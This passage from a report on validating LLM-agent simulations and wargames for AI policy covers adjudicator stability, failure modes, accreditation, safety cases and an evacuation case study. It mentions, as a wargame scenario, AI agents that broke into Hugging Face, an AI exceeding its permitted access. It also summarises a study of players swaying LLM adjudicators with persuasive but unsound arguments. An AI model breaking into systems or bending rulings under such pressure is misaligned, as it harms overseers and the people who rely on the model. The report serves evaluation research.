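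To separate the explanations, researchers need a crossed design that varies the training and the game independently. They could train one copy of an open model further on texts about coercion and another copy on an equal amount of text about crises that ended in a settlement. Each copy would play with and without an instruction to win the dispute, and with either free text or a menu, which makes eight combinations. With 30 games each, the experiment needs 240 games, fewer than Chupilkin ran.

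The invented figures below show how often nuclear weapons would be used under three explanations, averaged over the two kinds of move:

| Cause of escalation | Coercion texts, no set goal | Coercion texts, goal to win | Settlement texts, no set goal | Settlement texts, goal to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game's goal | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| The training texts | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Both together | 10% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

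League and Dawson observed results similar to those in the first two columns. Their results are evidence against the training texts being the sole cause, but fit the other two explanations equally well. Only results from the settlement-trained copy would distinguish between those two.

The researchers would have to keep the weapons, the adjudicator and the persona's format the same in all eight combinations, because changing the persona from prose to a list can alter how agents play. They should also add a player that picks moves at random from the menu. If random play leads to nuclear war in half of the games, the menu explains much of the escalation. Payne's accidents, which always replaced a move with a more severe one, would raise this baseline.

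Changing the language of the prompt is an easier way to vary the influence of training. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates whether the cultural associations a model has learned with a particular language, such as Japanese, can strengthen restraint. Translation may also change other things, including how well the model understands the scenario, so this method would complement the retrained copies rather than replace them.

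None of this would show how people behave. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games played only by models as wargames, because such games produce data about models. To support a claim about leaders, the researchers would also need human teams to play with and without the goal. If people escalate just as sharply when told to win, the models' response to the goal is realistic. Even without that comparison, an analyst of AI governance can learn that writing "your goal is to preserve your country's lead in AI" into a persona may decide the outcome before the first move.

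### When a language model decides what happens

An adjudicator can make a wargame unrealistic even if every player behaves like a real leader. Suppose a simulated United States bans exports of AI chips to China, and the adjudicating model writes that Chinese AI development has stopped within a month. The agent playing China responds by seizing a cargo ship. In reality, stockpiles might have lasted a year and left time to negotiate. Comparing the agent with Chinese diplomats would not reveal the error, since a diplomat who received the same false report might also have seized the ship. The adjudicator's rulings therefore have to be validated separately from the players' behavior.

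Stephen Downes-Martin, a specialist in wargame validity whom Epstein cites, describes the adjudicator as the dominant player rather than a neutral controller. He recommends analysing the adjudicator's behaviour as closely as the players'.

Epstein measured how stable the adjudicator's rulings were in nine games about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The players' script and the dice rolls were fixed, so only the rulings could differ. A player states an action and its odds of success, and the adjudicator turns the odds into a target on a 20-sided die. For example, an action with a 70 per cent chance succeeds on a roll of 7 or more. If the adjudicator thinks the player is too optimistic and raises the target to 10, the chance drops to 55 per cent, and a roll of 8 now fails.

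Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as adjudicators, and each ruled on the same 378 actions twice:

| Method | Who sets the target | Outcomes that changed on the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | A rulebook | None, since the rules are fixed |
| Semi-rigid | A model adjusts the rulebook's target | 3 to 6% |
| Free | A model alone | 14 to 16% |

Free adjudication changed about six outcomes per game, out of an average of 42 actions. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of model. Replacing one model with the other added only about 3 percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. The effect could be larger in a live game, because players would respond to each changed outcome and the two versions would diverge.

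Totals can hide such changes. A panel of four model adjudicators reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed every time a model ruled again. Epstein recommends that researchers publish the method of adjudication, how often repeat rulings by the same adjudicator differ, and the number of rulings behind each conclusion. These figures measure stability, not accuracy, since a rulebook that wrongly gives a chip ban a 90 per cent chance of success will apply the same wrong odds every time.

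Players can sometimes persuade a language-model adjudicator to give a more favourable ruling than the rules allow. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested 22 models in a tabletop role-playing game, using player moves phrased to win such rulings. Arguments that only sounded logical worked best. Average vulnerability was between 8.4 and 10.4 per cent in the four settings tested, but differences between models were much larger, and newer models were not reliably harder to sway. In a policy simulation, a player might write that a rival "cannot retaliate, since our earlier controls have already crippled its industry". If the adjudicator accepts this, the result reflects the player's writing skill instead of the two sides' power.

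Long games are also harder to adjudicate because the adjudicator has to remember its earlier rulings. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tests whether models that narrate stories stay consistent with established facts over many turns. A narrator may contradict an earlier fact or rewrite an action that a player has completed. In a crisis game, the adjudicator could rule in turn 12 as if a treaty that one side signed in turn 3 did not exist.

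One remedy is to let only code change the state of the game. In the text-adventure world of *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), one model translates the player's words into one of six permitted operations, and code checks the operation and updates the world. Another model, which has no access to the hidden facts, describes the result, and a scanner flags any usable information in the description that the code did not supply. Because the program enforces the rules at every step, a persuasive player cannot argue with them as they could with rules written in a prompt. The log records each translation, so a reviewer can see where the model misread a move.

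Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, connects language models to AFSIM, a simulation that the American military already uses to model weapons. This suits questions such as whether a missile reaches its target, but there is no established formula for predicting whether a parliament will believe a rival's promise to pause AI training. For questions of the second kind, the analyst can play the game several times with different rulings, for instance that chip stockpiles last one month, six months or a year. If the crisis escalates only in the one-month version, the result depends on the stockpiles, and she should find out how large they are.

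Weaker adjudication may be acceptable in teaching. War Room describes how the Army War College uses language models to speed up wargames in which students practice planning campaigns. A wrong ruling still gives students a situation to respond to, although instructors have to correct any false lesson it teaches.

### Five failure modes

Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, see the central danger in the fact that a model's words can determine both what an actor attempts and what then becomes true in the game. They name five failure modes. The examples here are invented and come from a simulated dispute over AI chips:

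| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A minister who already wants a chip ban has staff run simulations until one favours it, then presents the result as independent analysis |
| Adjudication opacity | The model rules that a cyberattack disabled half of a country's data centres, and nobody can find out why it was half |
| Role collapse | The agents for China, the United States and a chipmaker all start to reason like the same cautious analyst |
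| Escalation through adjudication | One side orders the inspection of a ship, the adjudicator adds a gunfight that neither side chose, and the other side retaliates |
| Failure of strategic imagination | Every run contains sanctions, speeches and cyberattacks, and none contains a move as unexpected as Van Riper's couriers |

Human wargames are also open to most of these failures. The controllers of Millennium Challenge, for example, produced something close to decision laundering. Role collapse is more characteristic of language models. In an early example, the study by Lamparth and colleagues, members of the simulated teams constantly agreed, and pacifists were indistinguishable from sociopaths. Failure of imagination is the hardest to detect, because even an analyst who reads 500 transcripts sees only the moves the model generated.

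Matlin and Riedl conclude from these dangers that no wargame involving language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. For now, they would use open-ended wargames to stress-test language-model agents that might influence decisions. For example, a ministry that plans to consult an AI adviser in a crisis could test the adviser in a simulated crisis to see whether it recommends a strike.

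### The case for cheap repeated play

The main argument for using models as players is that they can run experiments that are impractical with human players. League and Dawson think that the experiments needed to control for all the differences between players, adjudicators and game structures would be too large for even a well-funded human game. Models can play 240 games in the crossed design and start again the following week with one rule changed. They can also test the game itself. Before inviting 30 officials, a designer can check whether the opening scenario leads to war regardless of the players' instructions.

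Repetition reduces only random error. After 1,000 games, a war rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but that margin does not include the error introduced if the adjudicator wrongly assumes that chip stockpiles last a month. Human games have a modest advantage here because different umpires make different mistakes. Across 20 games with 20 umpires, some of those mistakes will offset each other or at least show up as disagreement, while a single model may repeat the same mistake in every game. Using several models helps for the same reason, though they learn from much the same texts and so may share mistakes.

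Matlin and Riedl are right about claims of frequency or effect, such as "a chip ban leads to war in 30 per cent of cases". No experiment so far justifies basing policy on such a number. But Matlin and Riedl's rule seems too strict for ideas that people can check by other means, such as a loophole in an export control. A risk remains that officials will spend their time on the options a model generated and overlook those it omitted.

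Analysts can therefore use human and model games for different parts of the same study. A ministry with money for only one human game about a chip dispute could first run a few hundred model games, using several models and several assumptions about stockpiles, and look for the decision that most affects the outcome. If that decision is whether China retaliates in the first week, former diplomats and trade officials could spend their two days on that week alone, while the adjudicators write down their reasons. If the players propose something that appeared in none of the model games, such as a quiet offer through a third country, the ministry has found a gap in its simulation and a possible way out of the crisis.

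## Deciding whether a simulation may inform a decision

A ministry that has tested its simulation still has to decide whether to rely on it. It can make the mistake of acting on an invalid simulation or of ignoring a valid one. The first mistake is easier to notice, because a failed policy usually leads to complaints and an inquiry, while nobody can point to the accidents that an ignored simulation would have helped to prevent. *[In]Credible Models* calls the second mistake a missed opportunity, and observes that many papers recommend a model as decision support but fewer report that anybody has used it.

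### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose a simulation recommends a policy that the ministry would otherwise not adopt. If the simulation is valid, the policy brings a gain of *B*. If it is invalid, the policy causes a loss of *L*. Both compare the policy with what the ministry would have done without the simulation. If *p* is the probability that the simulation is valid, the expected result of acting is:

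*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Acting is worthwhile if this is above zero, which means that *pB* must exceed *L* − *pL*. Adding *pL* to both sides and dividing by *B* + *L* gives the threshold:

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

If the gain *B* is 1 and the loss *L* is 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. At a probability of 0.7, the expected result is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the ministry should not act even though the simulation is probably valid. At 0.9, the expected result is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the ministry should act. If the gain were 4 and the loss 1, a probability above 0.2 would be enough.

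The ministry can lower the threshold by changing the policy. If making the law expire after a year reduces the loss from a mistake from 4 to 1 and leaves the gain at 1, the threshold falls to 0.5. When a lawyer can check a suggested loophole before anyone acts, the loss from a mistake is little more than the lawyer's fee.

The formula treats a simulation as either valid or invalid, although most are somewhere in between. *L* also has to be an average, because an invalid simulation sometimes recommends a good policy by luck.

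The hardest part is estimating *p*. An insurer would look up how often similar simulations had proved right, but AI governance has no such record. Reviewers can start from a guess and update it after each test, but to update it they need to know how often invalid simulations pass that test.

Suppose they consider a simulation as likely to be valid as not, and it passes a test that 90 per cent of valid simulations and 30 per cent of invalid ones pass. The probability that it is valid rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, which is below 0.8. A second, independent test with the same pass rates raises it to 0.9. But if both tests use patterns described in the language model's training data, an invalid simulation that passed the first will probably pass the second, and the probability stays near 0.75. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems with physical bodies,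 warns against pooling evidence without considering such shared causes.

Nobody knows the real pass rate of invalid simulations. The ministry could estimate it roughly by building several simulations it knows to be wrong, such as one in which companies never hide an incident, and counting how many pass its tests. It may not need a precise figure. Its reviewers' estimates of *p* could range from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, and still all fall below 0.8.

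### Accreditation step by step

Accreditation makes a named official responsible for this judgement. The US Coast Guard's *COMDTINST 5200.40*, an instruction from 2006, requires it when a simulation is a main input to a decision that could affect safety of life, and in several other cases, such as major purchases. The person in charge, the accreditation authority, is the senior manager who approves the use of the simulation or is responsible for the decision it supports. The procedure has seven steps:

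1. The authority decides whether a simulation suits the problem at all, and writes down its intended use.
2. The authority sets the criteria that the simulation must meet.
3. An accreditation agent, whom the authority appoints, plans the reviews and tests that would show whether it meets them. The authority approves this plan.
4. A verification and validation agent tests the simulation and documents the results.
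5. The accreditation agent assesses this evidence and writes a report.
6. The authority makes the decision in writing, and may accredit the simulation with limits.
7. If the simulation stays in use, the authority defines how much anyone may change it before it needs accreditation again.

The order matters because an authority that set its criteria after seeing the results could choose criteria the simulation had already met. A new field of application always requires a new decision. A simulated drug regulator would therefore lose its accreditation if a new persona turned it into an AI regulator. For LLM agents, the limits in the last step should also cover the model version, so that a provider's update triggers a review.

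A weakness of the procedure is that one person may hold several roles, and the US Coast Guard does not require independent testing, which can cost more. *[In]Credible Models* adapts the procedure for public administrations and recommends accreditors who are neither the modellers nor the officials on the project. The modellers keep a validation plan that lists every planned test and records its result and any later change to the model. Starting this plan early leaves time to obtain data and find experts.

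The paper illustrates the process with an imagined city that must decide whether to close its schools in a pandemic. The city recruits an epidemiologist, a sociologist and a modeller as accreditors. They ask for evidence that the simulation resembles the city, tests of its sensitivity and robustness, and a list of all its assumptions. In the accredited simulation, closing schools slows the disease somewhat, but lonely children may meet elsewhere and cancel out the benefit. The officials also consult other sources, then close the schools early and plan to reopen them gradually. According to the paper, a model is good if it does more good than harm in guiding such a choice, which is the threshold formula in words. The paper leaves testing the framework in a real case to future work.

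Once the policy is in force, officials compare the results with what the simulation predicted. Suppose it predicted that higher fines would cut injuries by 30 per cent, but injuries fell by only 5 per cent. The simulation may have been wrong, or inspectors may never have collected the higher fines. Officials can tell which only if they recorded how they carried out the policy. They should also have registered the prediction in advance.

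### NASA's credibility scale

NASA began developing its rules for simulations after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Under its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), engineers first rate, from 1 to 5, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be and how much the decision depends on the simulation. The simulation's influence gets the highest rating, "controlling", if there are no data from the real system or a similar one, and no other model.

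A grid combines the ratings for influence and consequences. A simulation with controlling influence over a decision with moderate consequences falls in the red zone and is a clear candidate for meeting every requirement of the standard. A simulation with negligible influence stays in the green zone even if the consequences are significant. Simulations of untried AI policies tend to fall in the red zone because little other evidence exists. A ministry can reduce a simulation's influence by collecting other evidence, for instance from a neighbouring industry.

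Engineers then rate the evidence on 11 factors, each from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. Five concern how the developers built the simulation, and six concern how somebody used it to obtain a particular result. This table covers the factors that language models affect most:

| Factor | What NASA wants to know | What a simulation with LLM agents would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | Where did the data used to build the model come from? | An account of the training data, and tests for contamination |
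| Validation | Do the results match the real system? | Comparisons with people or organisations on averages, spread and reactions to change |
| Use assessment | How similar is this use to earlier successful ones? | A new assessment after any change of persona, model or institution |
| Uncertainty | How large is the uncertainty, and where does it come from? | Variation between runs, between models and between adjudicators' rulings |
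| Robustness | Which inputs change the result? | Tests of wording, memory and turn order as well as of numbers |

The standard has no factor for whether simulated actors understand their situation, because it was designed for physical systems such as rockets. Anyone applying it to LLM agents would have to add evidence of task validity from the kind of audit used in the race game.

Level 1 of NASA's validation factor requires a model whose concept is correct and fits the problem. Level 2 requires results that match a similar system, level 3 the real system in a representative environment, and level 4 the real system across its full range of operation. The ministry's simulation of fines reproduced the fall in reports in a neighbouring industry, which looks like level 2. But NASA requires a correct concept at every level above 0, and the simulation's concept is wrong because its companies cannot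 hide incidents, so it scores 0.

In a handbook that accompanies the standard, NASA (2026) discusses AI models but treats generative AI tools as mostly outside the handbook's scope. It notes that developers of "open" models often publish only the weights, not the training data, which can make a model difficult or impossible to evaluate. Even level 1 for data pedigree requires knowing the sources of all significant data. Read strictly, this requirement gives a 0 to a simulation built on almost any commercial language model. That score should not rule out every use, since GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments well even though its training data are secret, but it is a reason to demand stronger tests on events that the model cannot have read about.

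NASA advises against combining the factors into one number. A simulation that was carefully programmed but modeled the wrong thing could receive level 4 for verification and level 0 for validation, and its average of 2 would sound acceptable. The automated system by Shrikant and colleagues produces a single weighted score, so an official who used it would also need to see the separate scores.

### Safety cases

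Ratings describe each piece of evidence but do not show whether the evidence together supports a conclusion. A safety case, which Matlin and Riedl want for wargames involving language models, sets out the argument from the evidence to the conclusion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through one for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Its claims rest on evidence, warrants state what each step of the argument depends on, and defeaters record what could undo a claim. Because the decision in this scenario is whether to fund more work, not whether to deploy the agent, the case argues only that the company could make a full case for safety once it has built the controls and collected the evidence.

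The same structure can support a claim that a simulation is valid for one use. Here is an invented case for using the ministry's simulation to plan staff numbers:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | With this model version and these prompts, the simulation predicts the staff hours needed for 30 to 80 incident reports a month to within 10 per cent |
| Evidence | Accurate predictions for 12 past months that nobody used to build or adjust it |
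| Warrant | Next year's reports will take about as long to read as past ones |
| Defeater | A new rule makes companies attach technical logs, which take longer to read |
| Reason to test again | A new model version, or more than 80 reports in a month |

The claim is deliberately narrow. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that hold only under stated constraints from outright assertions of safety, and no simulation with LLM agents has justified an outright assertion. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a strict rule that evidence about an agent in one deployment does not count for another deployment. This rule also seems right for simulations, since one change in a persona's format changed cooperation by 75 percentage points.

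A case for a simulation with LLM agents would need to list at least four possible defeaters: the model's training data described the outcome, the model recognised the experiment, the result depends on the wording of the prompt, or the adjudicator's rulings are wrong. The people who write the case usually want approval, so someone else should look for other defeaters.

### Emergency planners and 13,000 agents

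*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes one of the few cases in which officials have acted on such a simulation. From May 2024 to August 2025, the researchers worked with an American university's emergency planners, mainly five people responsible for preparedness and crisis communication.

In the first version, 100 agents played students and spread messages on a social network about a lockdown. The planners considered misinformation important but did not trust the simulation, because nobody could check it against the real communication, much of which would take place in private channels. The researchers and planners therefore switched to simulating the annual graduation ceremony, which they could watch.

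When the planners saw a version with 500 agents in a simplified stadium, they noticed at once that it lacked details they had not listed in advance, such as aisles, disabled guests and the volunteers who direct the crowd. The third version had 3,000 agents and a realistic stadium. One planner saw that crowds heading for distant exits collided long before they reached the gates, and used this to think about where volunteers should stand. The planners showed recordings of this version during volunteer training before the 2025 ceremony.

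The researchers then watched the ceremony. More than half of the people there were relatives and friends, and the worst congestion formed near the family seats, where students went to find them. The simulation had included no families. The researchers rebuilt it with nearly 13,000 agents, the size of the real crowd. GPT-4.1 made the agents' decisions and wrote their messages, while coded rules moved them around the stadium. Three planners judged that the simulated crowd now left the stadium much as the real one did, and this gave them what one called "some baseline trust". They were then willing to consider emergencies that none of them had seen.

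In the final round, the researchers compared ways to evacuate the stadium in severe weather or after a bomb threat. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut the time to evacuate 80 per cent of the agents by 23.0 per cent in the weather scenario. Moving the volunteers made little difference. This led to three proposals:

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Train volunteers to guide both nearby and distant groups during a localised threat | Adopted |
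| Use different procedures for different kinds of emergency | Adopted |
| Open the northwest exit | Under a formal feasibility review |

These decisions fit the threshold. Better training is cheap and easy to reverse, so it requires little confidence in the simulation. A new exit costs more, and the case for it depends on the 23 per cent figure, which the planners did not accept without a review.

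Adoption does not show that the simulation is valid. The planners were already using the third version in training when the ceremony showed that it left out more than half of the crowd. The match with the real crowd is also weak evidence, because the researchers had rebuilt and calibrated the simulation after watching the same ceremony. Only a later event could serve as held-out data. The ceremony also involved no emergency, and frightened people may behave differently from a calm crowd going to lunch. Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap and present the simulation as a tool for discussion and training, not as a forecast.

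The annual ceremony would be a better test. Before the next one, the researchers could record how long the simulation predicts each section will take to empty, then time the real crowd. An evacuation drill would be closer to a real emergency.

Adoption also depended on who had the authority to act. The planners could change their own training, but in a bomb threat the police take command. Li and colleagues conclude that such simulations are most likely to be worth the effort if officials can observe a recurring routine situation, control the measures under discussion, and describe the results in operational terms. They name national security strategy and the governance of online misinformation as areas that often lack the first two conditions, which much of AI governance also lacks.

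### Participation and accountability

A valid simulation can still do harm. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points out that a crowd simulation could help planners evacuate people or help an attacker cause the most damage. The paper proposes three preconditions for using simulations with LLM agents in policy.

Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Historical data on such groups partly reflect past discrimination, so a simulation that matches the data may repeat that discrimination while appearing scientific. A simulation of a marginalised group should play no significant role in a decision unless its developers have checked it against the group's own accounts, calibrated it with data the group helped gather, and disclosed which differences within the group it cannot capture.

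Second, nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Luo and colleagues distinguish consultation, in which people comment on finished results, from participation that shapes the simulation. In the latter, the people affected help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour. They also receive the results in plain language and can formally contest the interpretation.

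The third precondition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and validated it. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and people harmed by the decision need a way to challenge it. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish a report on each simulation that explains its design and validation, and to update the report with the simulation's successes and failures in use.

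The case for accountability is the strongest of the three, because it takes little effort and guards against the decision laundering that Matlin and Riedl describe. The participation requirement is harder to apply to AI governance, where the simulated population is often the companies that a rule would restrain. A company that helps choose the assumptions about its own behaviour can choose flattering ones. Luo and colleagues treat any divergence between the simulation and a community's own account as a failure of the model, but a company's account may itself be false, for instance if it says it reports every incident but does not. The ministry should still hear from companies, but it should also involve their employees and people injured by AI failures, and check all their accounts against independent records.

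Participation also takes time, and in an epidemic or a cyberattack the delay could do more harm than the simulation's errors. A ministry can shorten the delay by agreeing on the procedure and the participants before a crisis.

Requiring a simulation to meet all three preconditions when a minister's intuition has to meet none could also create a double standard, and officials may ignore a valid simulation and follow a worse guide. The preconditions are still reasonable, because a table of results can look more authoritative than an opinion and is harder for the public to dispute.

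### A graded standard

No organisation has issued a standard for simulations with LLM agents in AI governance. The table below synthesises the sources on validation, accreditation and accountability. Each row also requires the evidence in the rows above it.

| Use | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| **Brainstorming**: find possible moves, loopholes and side effects | The program works as specified. The model version and prompts are on record. Someone checks each idea without relying on the simulation. |
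| **Training and rehearsal**: let staff practise a procedure | The legal powers, deadlines and roles match real documents. Experts watch for false lessons. Routine situations look right to people who know them. |
| **Choosing what to investigate**: decide which mechanism to study or which version of a rule to try out | Agents pass comprehension tests and avoid plainly wrong moves. The result holds across wordings, several models and enough runs. Removing the supposed cause removes the effect. |
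| **Ranking options**: predict which of several policies will work better | Agents match people or organisations on spread and reactions as well as averages. Tests for contamination find no problem. Forecasts of similar cases beat a simple rule and a direct forecast from the same model. |
| **Estimating an effect**: predict how much a policy will change | Human data correct the estimate under both the old and the new policy. Past estimates of similar effects were accurate. The stated range covers differences between models and adjudicators. |
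| **Choosing a policy**: let the result tip the decision | Real-world evidence, such as a trial, supports the causal claim. Independent reviewers approve. A named official accredits the simulation for this use. The people affected can contest it, and a plan exists for evaluation afterwards. |

The third row roughly matches the mechanism claims in the TRAILS scheme. Ye and colleagues argue for adding such robustness audits to the usual checks of realism. For the last row, even *SocioVerse2* (2026), which describes a simulation with up to 19,235 agents, concludes that claims about real-world causal effects require external validation.

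The main danger is that people use a simulation for a purpose further down the table without new evidence. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* warns that people may read a simulation as a causal model when its developers have only shown that it produces plausible text. This can happen gradually, for instance if a chart from a brainstorming session appears in a briefing and then in a speech. Each chart should therefore be labeled with its approved use.

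A ministry may have to choose a policy before any simulation meets the requirements in the last row. It can still use its simulation for the purposes the evidence supports, and base the choice on other grounds.

### Would mandatory incident reporting reduce unsafe development?

Suppose a ministry is considering a law that requires AI companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and wants to know whether the law would reduce unsafe development. Since the law could raise the number of reports, the ministry needs another measure of unsafe development. Inspectors could check the companies' records and count the releases for which a company skipped a required safety test.

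The closest simulations leave most of the question open. Dave and colleagues' market includes incidents, audits and sanctions, but they offer it as a source of hypotheses. In the race game no regulator intervenes, and results differed between models on whether a higher risk makes companies more careful. PolicyCast's outcome test covers only whether bills pass, so it leaves out whether they work.

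The evidence already supports using simulations for brainstorming. In a simulation of a draft incident-reporting rule, for example, a company agent might stop looking for a certain type of failure so that it has no incidents of that type to report. A lawyer can then read the draft to see whether the reporting duty covers only known incidents.

The simulation can also support training and rehearsal once the ministry has checked the simulated forms, deadlines and legal powers. Real compliance staff could practise with a simulated incident and find out whether 72 hours is long enough to establish what happened.

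**Choosing what to investigate.** The ministry's own simulation could reach this level, because the tests are affordable and current models can pass many of them. Suppose the simulated companies hide more incidents when their reports are public than when they are confidential. If this result holds across changes of wording and model, and disappears when the simulated public can no longer see the reports, the ministry has a good reason to test confidential reporting with real companies, though it does not yet know whether they would behave the same way.

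The evidence does not justify using the simulation to rank options, estimate the law's effect or choose the policy. Nobody has shown that simulated AI companies react to a reporting duty as real ones do, and no simulation has a record of forecasting the effects of similar laws. The question also meets only some of Li and colleagues' conditions. The ministry controls the reporting rules and regularly receives reports, but it cannot routinely observe the unsafe development that the law is supposed to reduce.

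A trial could supply part of the missing evidence. With ten companies, the ministry could draw lots to choose five to start reporting in January, and the other five would start in July. Inspectors who do not know which group a company is in would count the safety tests it skips before July. If reporting had no effect, all five early companies would skip fewer tests than all five later ones in only one of the 252 possible draws, so even a small trial could detect a large and consistent effect. It would probably miss a small effect, and its result might be misleading if the later companies changed their behaviour in anticipation of reporting.

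Before the trial starts, the ministry should register the simulation's forecast and the baselines it has to beat. One correct forecast would begin the track record that reviewers need to estimate *p*, but it would not make the simulation valid for choosing policies.
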